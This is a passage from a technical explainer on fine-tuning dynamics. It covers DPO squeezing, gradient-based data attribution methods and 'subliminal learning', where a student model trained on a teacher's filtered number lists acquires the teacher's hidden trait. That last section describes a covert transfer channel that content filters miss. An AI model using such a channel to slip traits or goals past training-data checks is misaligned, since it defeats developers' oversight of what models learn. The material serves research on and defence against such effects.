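The average of these changes, weighted by the probabilities, is 0.0615. Subtracting it gives the predicted changes in log-probability:

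| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Change in log-probability | Probability after (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | +0.080 | +0.0185 | 0.814 |
| Second | 0.15 | +0.015 | −0.0465 | 0.143 |
| Third | 0.05 | −0.095 | −0.1565 | 0.043 |

The step targeted only the third token, but the second also becomes less likely. Its logit rises, but by less than the average. The first token gains 0.014 in probability, and almost half of that gain comes from the second token.

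In general, when a step pushes down token $y$, the predicted change for any other token $i$ is

$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta k \Big( \pi_i + \pi_y - \sum_j \pi_j^2 \Big)$$

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. It equals $1/V$ when all $V$ tokens are equally likely and approaches 1 when one token has nearly all the probability. The most probable token other than the rejected token $y$ always gains probability. Any other token loses probability if its probability plus that of $y$ is less than the sum of squares. The effect is therefore strongest when the model is confident and $y$ was already unlikely.

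Ren and Sutherland reach the same conclusions through a longer derivation and demonstrate them with a simulated 50-class classifier. When the distribution was nearly uniform, pushing one class down spread its probability evenly over the rest. When several classes were fairly probable, pushing down the most probable one moved its probability mainly to the next most probable classes. Pushing down a class that started at about $10^{-5}$ raised only the most probable class, and even the next most probable classes fell.

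### Where the probability went during DPO

Ren and Sutherland looked for the missing probability in the language models by recording the log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the preferred answer, given the correct earlier tokens. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO, a larger gain than the preferred answers had made in supervised fine-tuning. For a 60-token answer, the typical probability of the top token would have risen from 0.15 to 0.35.

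These tokens may not form a sensible sentence, because each was chosen to follow a correct beginning rather than the model's own earlier choices. The top token at a position can also change during training. So the curve shows that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but not that they concentrated on one particular answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrases after DPO.

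More supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the tracked answers fall faster. In DPO runs after 0, 1 and 10 epochs of supervised fine-tuning with the same learning rate, they fell fastest after 10. Longer supervised fine-tuning leaves the model more confident and the rejected answers less likely, which are the two conditions for strong squeezing.

The factor $1 - a$ doesn't prevent this, because it depends on how far the model has moved from its frozen copy, not on how unlikely the rejected answer is. At the start of DPO the two models are identical, so $a$ is one half for every pair, even if the rejected answer is already a trillion times less likely than the preferred one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which extends the decomposition to models that take images and text, also ties squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model easily tells apart from preferred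 ones. It attributes the effect to the poorly controlled gradient from these answers rather than to an inherent flaw in preference tuning.

### When the two halves of a pair cancel

The one-token calculation differs from DPO, which always pushes one answer up as it pushes another down. Suppose a step pushes the second token up and the third down with equal strength, after the same text. The parts of the residuals that contain the model's own probabilities cancel, so the logits change by (0, +0.1, −0.1) and the log-probabilities by −0.01, +0.09 and −0.11. The leading token's probability falls slightly, so this step causes no squeezing.

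Ren acknowledges this objection, which Razin and colleagues had also raised, and replies that the cancellation is exact only at the first token. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't", each later token follows different text, so the two pushes no longer cancel. The effect could then build up over long answers and many steps.

To test this, Ren trained a very small model on random sequences. The model has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from the previous one alone. Its predictions became flatter when it was trained on only preferred sequences, and more concentrated when it was trained on equal numbers of preferred and rejected sequences. The concentration matches what happens in DPO, but it isn't clear evidence of squeezing. Random pairs push each logit up or down at random. Even if the probability terms cancelled exactly, nothing would pull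 the logits back together, so they would drift apart and the predictions would become more concentrated.

### Making rejected answers likelier first

If squeezing is strongest when the rejected answers are unlikely, supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected answers should make the later DPO stage less harmful. Ren and Sutherland proposed this method and tested it with Qwen1.5-1.8B on Anthropic-HH. The log-probabilities of the tracked answers fell more slowly during DPO than with the usual method, and the log-probability of the top tokens dropped sharply at the start instead of rising.

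They then asked two other language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, which method gave the more helpful answers to about 1,000 test questions. The figures are the share of comparisons that the new method won:

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The new method is slightly behind before DPO, as expected of a model trained on worse answers, and ahead afterward. With about 1,000 comparisons, random variation could produce the 51.5%, but not the figures after four epochs. The comparison left out answers that had degenerated into repetition, a failure that squeezing is supposed to cause. Ren and Sutherland observed less of it with the new method, so the table may understate the benefit. However, the new method also trains on twice as many answers before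 DPO, which might help for reasons unrelated to squeezing.

Training on answers generated by the model itself is a safer way to avoid pushing down unlikely answers, since the model usually generates answers that already have fairly high probability. If the three tokens had started at 0.50, 0.15 and 0.35, pushing the third down would have raised the second by 0.0105 instead of lowering it. Ren uses this to explain why DPO tends to work better with answers from the current model. It may also partly explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In the jigsaw-puzzle experiments by Zhang, Dong and colleagues, however, training on the model's own correct solutions preserved most of its old abilities without any downward push, so squeezing can't be the whole reason. A model's predictions can also still narrow when it is trained on its own answers.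 *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* splits the tangent kernel into two components to study how reinforcement-learning updates spread and why the model's outputs become less varied.

### A kernel that moves but keeps its order

All these explanations apply a formula for one step to thousands of steps. A constant kernel would justify this, but Ren and Sutherland think that assumption is probably too strong for language model fine-tuning. Ren makes the weaker assumption that the relative influence of an update on different observed examples stays fairly stable. If training on a 4 affects a 9 more than a 0 early in the run, it should still do so later, even if both effects have grown or shrunk.

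Ren checked this by training a digit classifier for 1,000 epochs and measuring the average kernel norm between each pair of digits. The ranking of digits by how strongly each update affected them was unsettled for roughly the first 30 epochs, then stayed fairly stable even though the overall size of the kernel still changed a lot. The side effects therefore accumulated. The network gave noticeable probability to "9" for images of a 4 and to "4" for images of a 9, which faded only as training converged.

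With the ranking stable, most of the change over time must come from the residual. Ren shows this with a small network that sorts random points into three classes. For a point with the wrong label, the prediction first moved towards the correct class and later towards the label. Early on, the correctly labelled neighbours have large residuals, and their combined effect is greater than that of the one wrong label. Once the network has learned the neighbours, their residuals are small and the wrong label has the greater effect. The rephrasings in the language models rise and fall in the same general way, with the pull from other examples fading sooner than the pressure against it.

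A stable ranking of kernel norms supports much weaker predictions than a constant kernel would. Suppose an update's kernel norm starts at 3 for one answer and 2 for another, and the norms later grow to 30 and 2.1. The ranking is the same, but the first answer now changes ten times as much as before for the same residual. The assumption of a stable ranking can therefore help predict which answer will respond more strongly, but not how much either will change or when it will start to fall.

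A ranking found in a digit classifier may not hold in a language model, and measurements from other language models don't settle whether it does. Wang, Liu and colleagues found high cosine similarities, which are possible even if the entries change order. The order could also stay the same under the larger relative changes that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

For most of the curves, Ren and Sutherland judged kernel sizes by how alike the texts looked, and sometimes they inferred them from the curve itself. The probability of an unrelated English sentence generally began to fall earlier than that of a preferred answer from the test set. They took this as a sign that the test answer has a larger kernel value with the training answers, then used that larger value to explain why its probability fell later. This interpretation is reasonable, but it can't be tested with the same curve it was inferred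 from.

In other cases, the account led to predictions that could have failed. Training on the rejected answers was expected to reverse the order of the rephrasings, the most probable tokens were expected to gain probability during DPO, and making the rejected answers more likely before DPO was expected to weaken the squeezing. All three predictions were correct, but they covered only the direction of each change, not its size. For a stricter test, one could measure the kernel between a few hundred answers in the pretrained model and use it to calculate, before training, when each answer's probability should begin to fall.

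## Ranking training examples by gradient inner products

Ren and Sutherland started from the training data and followed its effects on other answers. Data attribution does the reverse, tracing an answer back to the training examples that made it more likely. A simple method based on the one-step formula is to compute the inner product of each training example's gradient with the gradient of the observed answer and rank the examples by the result.

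A single inner product covers only one step, and the gradients change during a run. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore adds up the one-step effects at several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(u, o) = \sum_i \eta_i\; g_o(\theta_i) \cdot g_u(\theta_i)$$

Here $g_o$ and $g_u$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the observed and trained answers at checkpoint $\theta_i$, and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that checkpoint. With one checkpoint per epoch, each term stands in for the step in which the model trained on the example. Pruthi and colleagues used these scores to find mislabelled training data.

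### Choosing training data with LESS

*LESS* adapts this sum to choose data before training. From about 270,000 instructions with answers, the method picks the 5% that should most improve a model on a target benchmark, given a few examples from that benchmark. The choice is circular, because the checkpoints depend on which data the model trains on. To get around this, the researchers first trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the data for four epochs, then computed all the gradients at the four resulting checkpoints. The score is

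$$\text{LESS}(u, o) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i\, \cos\big(P^\top g_o(\theta_i),\; P^\top a_u(\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$, $a_u$ is the direction in which Adam would move the parameters after seeing the training example, and $P$ is a random matrix that shortens each vector to 8,192 numbers.

Ranking by cosine similarity corrects a bias towards short answers. The training loss is an average over the answer's tokens, and averaging many gradients that point in different directions gives a short vector. If the token gradients had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, their average would have length 0.5 for a 4-token answer and 0.05 for a 400-token one. Ranking by inner product favoured short answers so heavily that the resulting models were markedly worse. Normalising the gradients also stops a few very large ones from dominating the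 ranking, which is why *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, normalises them too.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on the selected data and compared them with models trained on a random 5% and on everything. Each cell gives the scores for random data, LESS and the full dataset, in that order:

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | TydiQA (questions in nine languages) | BBH (reasoning problems) |
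|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the full dataset in five. In one of those, Mistral on BBH, a random 5% of the data also beat the full dataset, so part of that gain came from training on less data.

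The gains don't seem to depend on using the exact kernel of the model being trained. Choosing data for the other two models with Llama-2-7B's gradients gave better results than using the models' own gradients in three of six cases, and equal results in a fourth. The short preliminary training run mattered much more. With gradients from Llama-2-7B before this run, the average score was 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the standard method. This suggests that the pretrained model's kernel is a poor guide to useful data, although the comparison also changed the formula, because Adam's running averages don't exist before training.

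The LESS paper concluded that the method finds examples that require the same kind of reasoning as the target task. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, tested this by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or a structured JSON record. After correcting for noise within each dataset, they found that gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 across different benchmarks with the same answer format, and about zero within the same benchmark across different formats. In the data LESS selected for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the full pool.

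For a Bengali question about a passage of text, LESS selected an English question about a passage, while simpler methods selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks. This is one of the examples offered as evidence that LESS selects for shared reasoning. But both questions also call for a short answer taken from the passage, and this shared format could explain the selection equally well.

These findings are consistent with the one-step formula. Training on multiple-choice questions does make a model more likely to answer with a letter, and Kim and colleagues accept that data in the right format often improves benchmark scores. Their result is that a high gradient inner product between two examples can predict a real improvement but doesn't mean the examples teach the same skill.

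### Estimating the effect of leaving an example out

TracIn adds up an example's one-step effects. Influence functions use only the final model to estimate the effect of leaving the example out of training. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

Suppose training has reached a minimum of the total loss, where the gradients of all the training examples cancel. Raising the weight of one example from 1 to $1 + \varepsilon$ upsets this balance, and the minimum moves by about $\varepsilon H^{-1} g_u$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describes its curvature. The observed log-probability then changes by $\varepsilon$ times

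$$g_o^\top H^{-1} g_u$$

Leaving the example out means setting $\varepsilon = -1$, which is no longer a small change.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian $H$ has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to invert it directly. EK-FAC approximates each layer's part of the matrix using two much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model before that was a vision model with 300 million. Training also rarely stops at a true minimum, and $H$ may have no inverse, so researchers usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, which is called damping. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* therefore interprets the score as the response to giving an example more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the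 effect of retraining without it.

Following the run step by step avoids these assumptions. For SGD, the exact derivative of the final log-probability with respect to an example's weight is

$$\sum_{t} \eta\; g_o(\theta_T)^\top\, (I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{t+1})\; g_u(\theta_t)$$

with one term for each step $t$ that trained on the example. $H_s$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $s$, and each factor describes how a later step changes the displacement that the example caused. TracIn leaves out these factors and takes both gradients at the same checkpoint. Influence functions correspond to a long run in which the gradients and the Hessian stay the same, because the factors then form a geometric series that sums to $H^{-1}$. For a single parameter with a curvature of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the series is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + \dots) = 0.5$, which is indeed the inverse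 of 2.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies influence functions to a linearised model. Like GradEx, it takes the log-odds of the correct answer as the output and uses that output's gradients, shortened by a random projection, as the features $\varphi$. The score is

$$\varphi_o^\top\, (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \varphi_u\, (1 - p_u)$$

where $\Phi$ has one row of features for each training example. TRAK can average over several trained models to reduce noise.

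All these scores are inner products of two gradients with some weighting between them:

| Score | Weighting between the two gradients | Where the gradients come from |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | None | Several checkpoints |
| LESS | Adam's rescaling of the training gradient, a random projection, and scaling to length 1 | Checkpoints of a short preliminary run |
| Influence functions | Inverse of the damped Hessian | The final model |
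| TRAK | Inverse of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, after a random projection | One or more final models |
| Exact derivative | The factors for all later steps | Each step on the example, and the final model |

Without weighting, the score is the tangent kernel multiplied by the residuals on both sides. Weighting by an inverse Hessian reduces the influence of directions in which the loss curves strongly, which tend to be shared by many training examples. The LESS score isn't symmetric because it applies Adam only to the training gradient, just as the SignGD kernel applies the sign function to only one gradient.

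### Why exact methods can disagree

These scores would differ even if the model were exactly linear. For the two near-duplicate training examples, with kernel values of 0.9 with each other and 0.8 with the test point, kernel regression gives weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ that satisfy

$$c_1 + 0.9\,c_2 = 1, \qquad 0.9\,c_1 + c_2 = 1$$

Both weights are 0.526, so each example contributes $0.8 \times 0.526 = 0.421$ to the total rise of 0.842. Either example alone would raise the output by 0.8. "Influence" can therefore mean several different numbers:

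| What "influence" means | Value for each example |
|---|---|
| Effect of the first step on the example | $0.8\eta$ |
| Its share of the total change | 0.421 |
| Effect of leaving it out and retraining | 0.042 |
| Rate of change with its weight, after complete training | 0 |

TracIn gives 0.421 if we compute it for the test output at every step. The scores of all the examples then add up to the total change.

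The last row is zero because complete training fits both targets exactly, whatever positive weights the examples have. Halving one example's weight only makes the model take longer to fit it. Removing the example does change the result, but an influence function is a derivative with respect to the example's weight and doesn't capture this change. If we add a penalty of $0.05\,\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, so that the fit is no longer exact, the influence function gives 0.020, while the actual effect of leaving the example out is 0.073.

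The appropriate number depends on the purpose. If the two examples had taught the model something harmful, the leave-one-out effects would suggest that neither mattered much, even though deleting both would undo the whole 0.842, ten times the sum of the separate effects. In data selection, the opposite mistake is to overestimate the combined effect, which can happen when examples are scored separately. *LESS* acknowledges that its method would give two identical examples the same high score, as if the second helped as much as the first.

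### Tests against retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodelling score. Researchers remove many random subsets from the training data, retrain the model without each one and measure the loss on a test example. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of the removed examples, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the changes in loss. A score of 1 means the method ranked every subset correctly, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

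Two training runs on the same data give different models if the order of the batches differs, and no score based on the data can predict that difference. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed this variation by fixing the batch order and every other random choice. They then computed the exact derivative with respect to each example's weight by differentiating backwards through the entire run, including Adam's updates. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA on instructions, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing 1% of the data was 0.97. TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than random guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two methods, since they estimate the average over many possible runs and the test concerned one particular run.

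Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, repeated the test with their own software. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on reduced data and measured the loss on 50 test examples:

| Method | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 |

SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. TrackStar is an influence-function method that compresses and normalises the gradients so that it can handle very large datasets. Based on the squared linear correlations, MAGIC explains about 96% of the variation between subsets, SOURCE 19%, EK-FAC 9% and TrackStar 4%. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a method that avoids the Hessian. Its best score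 on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters was 0.11, though this was a harder test because each retrained model used only half the data.

MAGIC is also a first-order approximation, but it linearises the final result in the weights of the training examples, not in the model's parameters, and it uses the actual gradients and curvature at every step. Its success therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning is lazy. The tangent kernel can change a great deal during the run, as long as it changes in nearly the same way when 1% of the data is missing. The changes become less similar as more data is removed, and Ilyas and Engstrom found lower correlations when they removed up to 20%.

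The main obstacle to using MAGIC is that each test example needs its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training itself. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, and many standard procedures don't.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, share backward passes between test examples. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can compute the influence on any weighted sum of test losses. Their method SPELL computes the influence on a limited number of these sums and estimates the individual scores from the results. For a fine-tuned language model with 92 million parameters and 500 test examples, SPELL's correlation was 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100, compared with 0.995 for the exact calculation, which takes 500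 passes. A second method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of scores with lower squared error than SPELL but had lower correlations. Squared error depends mostly on the test examples with the largest influences, whereas the correlation test counts all test examples equally.

Chen and colleagues' exact scores were more accurate in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. When they removed 5% of the data, the correlation was 0.996 for the fine-tuned language model but only 0.78 for an image classifier with random starting weights. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but starting from a good model probably makes the result of training less sensitive to any one part of the data.

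Random subsets are also an unusually hard test for a rough method, because their effects are all similar. In practice, developers mostly want to find the few examples with the largest effects. Quirke and colleagues tested MAGIC on this task, using a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned mostly on documents about hazardous topics. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and retraining raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

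### Why relevant examples can get low scores

Instead of retraining, many studies use the simpler check of whether the highest-ranked examples look relevant. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on examples sorted into classes, then checked whether the top-ranked example for each test case came from the same class. For ten kinds of sentence transformation, three gradient-based methods succeeded on 14–39% of the test cases with Llama, while comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded every time. For arithmetic problems, all the methods succeeded at least 98% of the time with Llama. When 20 harmful examples were mixed with 230 harmless ones, the gradient methods identified the harmful data in at most 7% of cases with Llama, while comparing representations identified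 it in 98%.

An example from the same class isn't necessarily the one that changed the answer, so these figures alone don't show that the influence estimates were wrong. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the data each method chose. The data chosen by representation similarity gave better results for sentence transformations and for recognising emotions, which is stronger evidence against the influence estimates.

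Two of their explanations for the failure are less convincing. One is that if the Hessian has low rank, damping makes $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ nearly equal to $I/\lambda$, so influence functions reduce to plain inner products. Low rank isn't enough for this. In a direction where $H$ has an eigenvalue of 10, damping of 0.1 gives an inverse of 0.099, while $I/\lambda$ gives 10. Training gradients tend to lie in such directions because the curvature comes largely from the same gradients. Methods with and without a Hessian often gave similar results, but poor approximations of the Hessian could also cause that.

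Li and colleagues also argue that changes in the parameters don't reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and on harmless ones moved Llama's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples made the model comply with dangerous requests. However, the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, which is about what we would expect if they had moved at right angles to each other. The parameters had moved in different directions, which an inner product takes into account.

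In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its 50 highest-ranked documents were the right ones. For EK-FAC, the corresponding figures were 70% and 45%. BM25, a standard search method that only compares words, did well throughout, although the invented names made its task easier.

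The problem comes from the residual, $1 - p$. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is this residual times the gradient of the negative log-odds. After fine-tuning, the model is confident about the tokens that state the new fact. If such a token has a probability of 0.99, the residual scales its gradient by 0.01, while an unpredictable name elsewhere in the document, with a probability of 0.1, has its gradient scaled by 0.9. This is also why the near-duplicates had zero influence after complete training. One document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 with ordinary gradients, which gave the highest scores to irrelevant item names in it, and 12th with log-odds gradients.

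Long documents dilute the signal further, because the score averages over all the tokens and only a few of them state the fact. Yu and colleagues therefore counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. One test used plain inner products, 50 documents per fact, and misleading documents that imitated the questions. In that test, counting only the top ten tokens raised the share of correct documents from 1% to 30%. Log-odds gradients alone raised it to 35%, and the two changes together raised it to 100%. Log-odds gradients give a learned token the weight it had when the model was still learning it, so strictly speaking they no longer estimate the effect of one more training step on the finished model.

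Yu and colleagues then tested log-odds gradients by retraining on an existing collection of factual statements. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced the retrained model's accuracy by 8% when TRAK used ordinary gradients and by 40% when it used log-odds gradients. Using log-odds gradients and restricting the score to ten tokens increased the drop from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for plain inner products. In this test, the ten-token restriction made little difference once they had switched to log-odds.

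A method that finds influential examples may not find the ones a person would expect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch with and without all the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact. This confirmed which sentences had taught the model each construction or fact. They then tested whether three attribution methods ranked those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact. A model can learn part of a grammatical rule from related constructions, so the methods may have been right to rank some of these examples highly.

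### Symmetry and logic in measured influences

Researchers can also measure the influence of a single training step directly instead of estimating it. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* trains a fresh copy of a model on each example and measures the change in loss on all the others. In one experiment, the starting model was a small image classifier trained to recognise clothing, and each copy was trained on a single handwritten digit. The influences were roughly symmetric, as the first-order approximation predicts for SGD. They were also no smaller for digits with added noise, so a noisy image affected a clean one about as much as the clean one affected it. The researchers consider this a flaw because a good learner should give clear examples more weight, a distinction that a symmetric score can't make.

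The language experiments used Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and statements about invented things, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". The influences were generally asymmetric. The experiments measured the loss per token to allow for differences in length, but averaging this way doesn't break the symmetry if training uses the same average. The asymmetry must therefore come from something the SGD formula leaves out, such as the optimiser, the curvature or numerical error.

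The asymmetry didn't follow logic. After learning that one thing belonged to a set, the model didn't favour the correct direction over the reverse. It also didn't draw conclusions from two separate statements. After training on "a klarbu is a pimjon" and "all pimjons have a greev", it was hardly more likely to say that a klarbu has a greev. The model did much better when the same statements were in the prompt instead.

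The experiment doesn't support the researchers' broad conclusion that popular models can't generalise or reason in the way they appear to. To first order, the effects of two training examples add up. Neither statement alone is enough to tell whether a klarbu has a greev, so the sum of their separate effects can't be expected to give the answer either. Combining the statements requires an interaction between the two training steps, which is a second-order effect and is almost zero at the researchers' very low learning rate of $10^{-6}$. In a prompt, the model reads both statements together and can combine them without changing its parameters.

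## Students that acquire a teacher's trait from unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model trains on text written by a teacher model and acquires one of the teacher's traits, although the text is unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the best-known version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To make the teacher, they told a copy of the model that it loved cats, using a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then used LoRA to train a fresh copy of the model, without the system prompt, on up to 10,000 of these lists. Asked for its favourite animal, this student chose the cat in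 91.1% of 2,000 answers, compared with 3.1% for the model before this training and 2.9% for a student whose teacher had no system prompt.

Developers often train models on the outputs of other models, and a filter for objectionable content will find none in a list of numbers. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unclear and acknowledge that favourite animals and trees are simple traits.

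Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, point to evidence against the explanation that the numbers carry a faint meaning. For example, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. But in earlier work, shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the signal, and other language models could not identify the trait from the lists. Transfer also works best when the teacher and student start as the same model, whereas any capable model should be able to pick up a meaning.

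### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the effect without any meaning in the data. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters that both models start from, and $\theta_0 + \delta$ the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the trait. Let $f$ be the list of all the outputs that the student has to imitate, and $J$ the matrix of their gradients at $\theta_0$. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\delta$. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its residual is $-J\delta$, and one step of SGD changes its parameters by

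$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\, \delta$$

The inner product of this step with the teacher's displacement is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \delta^\top J^\top J\, \delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. It moves closer unless the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the imitated outputs ($J\delta = 0$).

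Moving closer to the teacher affects the trait because of how the teacher acquired it. Suppose the teacher took one small gradient step on a trait loss $L$, so that $\delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L$. The student's imitation step then changes its own trait loss by

$$\nabla L \cdot \Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \le 0$$

Language models imitate probabilities rather than raw outputs, but the sign is the same. If the student trains on the teacher's full distribution at each position, $\lVert J\delta \rVert^2$ becomes a sum of variances, which can't be negative. Each term is the variance, under the student's probabilities, of the differences between the teacher's and student's logits at that position.

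### What the theorem does not cover

The guarantee for the trait is weaker than the one for the direction of the student's step. Suppose a model has two parameters, its visible output is $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and its trait is $\theta_1 - 2\theta_2$. A teacher displaced by (3, 1) has a visible output 4 higher and a trait 1 higher. Imitating the visible output increases both of the student's parameters by $4\eta$. This step has an inner product of $16\eta$ with (3, 1), so the student moves towards the teacher, but its trait falls by $4\eta$. This can't happen if the teacher took a single small step on the trait itself, because its displacement would then be a multiple of (1, −2).

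The theorem also covers only the student's first step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, emphasise that each later step has its own gradients, which may no longer point towards the teacher. In the lazy regime, however, this isn't a problem. If $J$ stays fixed, training the student for a time $t$ displaces it by

$$\left(I - e^{-\eta t J^\top J}\right)\delta$$

The inner product with $\delta$ can only grow during training. By the end, the student has recovered only the part of $\delta$ that affects the imitated outputs. In the two-parameter example, the student stops at (2, 2), where its visible output matches the teacher's exactly.

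If the student doesn't start from $\theta_0$, its residual also includes the difference between the two starting models, and its gradients differ from those at $\theta_0$. The inner product can then have either sign. If the teacher's displacement is large, $J\delta$ no longer describes how the teacher's outputs changed. Zhang and Chen varied the size of the displacement in small image classifiers. As it grew, the students' accuracy first rose, as the teachers got better, and then fell.

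Adam also falls outside the theorem, because its rescaling of each parameter's step can make the inner product negative.

### Learning digits from noise

The simplest test uses a classifier of handwritten digits with a few extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits through its ten class outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on a digit or a label. Li and colleagues ran this test with 20 extra outputs and a teacher that classified 96.4% of digits correctly:

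| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layer | 73.11% |
| Different start | 9.52% |
| Same start, training only the extra output layer | 8.37% |
| No training | 8.37% |

The third row confirms that a shared start matters. The fourth row provides little evidence, because training only the extra output layer can't change the class outputs.

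To explain the first row, Li and colleagues use a cross-task kernel. The tangent kernel compares gradients of the same kind of output on two inputs, while this one compares the class outputs on a digit with the extra outputs on a noise image:

$$K = J_{\text{class}}(x_o)\, J_{\text{extra}}(x_u)^\top$$

Suppose the teacher took one step on the digit $x_o$ with learning rate $\eta_T$ and residual $G$. One imitation step on the noise image $x_u$ then changes the student's class logits on that digit by

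$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, K K^\top G$$

Training on the digit's label would give the same expression with the ordinary kernel in place of $\eta_T K K^\top$. Since $KK^\top$ has no negative eigenvalues, the imitation step, to first order, lowers the loss on the digit or leaves it unchanged. If the teacher has trained for many steps, the formula has extra terms from other digits and from changes in the gradients. Li and colleagues treat these terms as noise that averages out, but don't prove this.

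The kernel also suggests that a student with few extra outputs should learn less. For a single noise image, the rank of $KK^\top$ can't exceed the number of extra outputs, which limits how many independent changes the image can make to the class logits. The combined effect of many images can have a higher rank, because different images activate different hidden units. Accuracy did rise sharply as the number of extra outputs grew from 1 to 10, and then levelled off, reaching about 83% at best.

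Noise also worked better than real digits as the input for imitation. Li and colleagues argue that real images use only a narrow range of the network's features, leaving some of the kernel close to zero. But two digits have more in common than a digit and random noise, so the kernel between them should often be large. Poor conditioning may be a better explanation, because digits resemble one another and the student may be slow to learn the differences, as with the near-duplicate training examples.

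### Weak alignment over many steps

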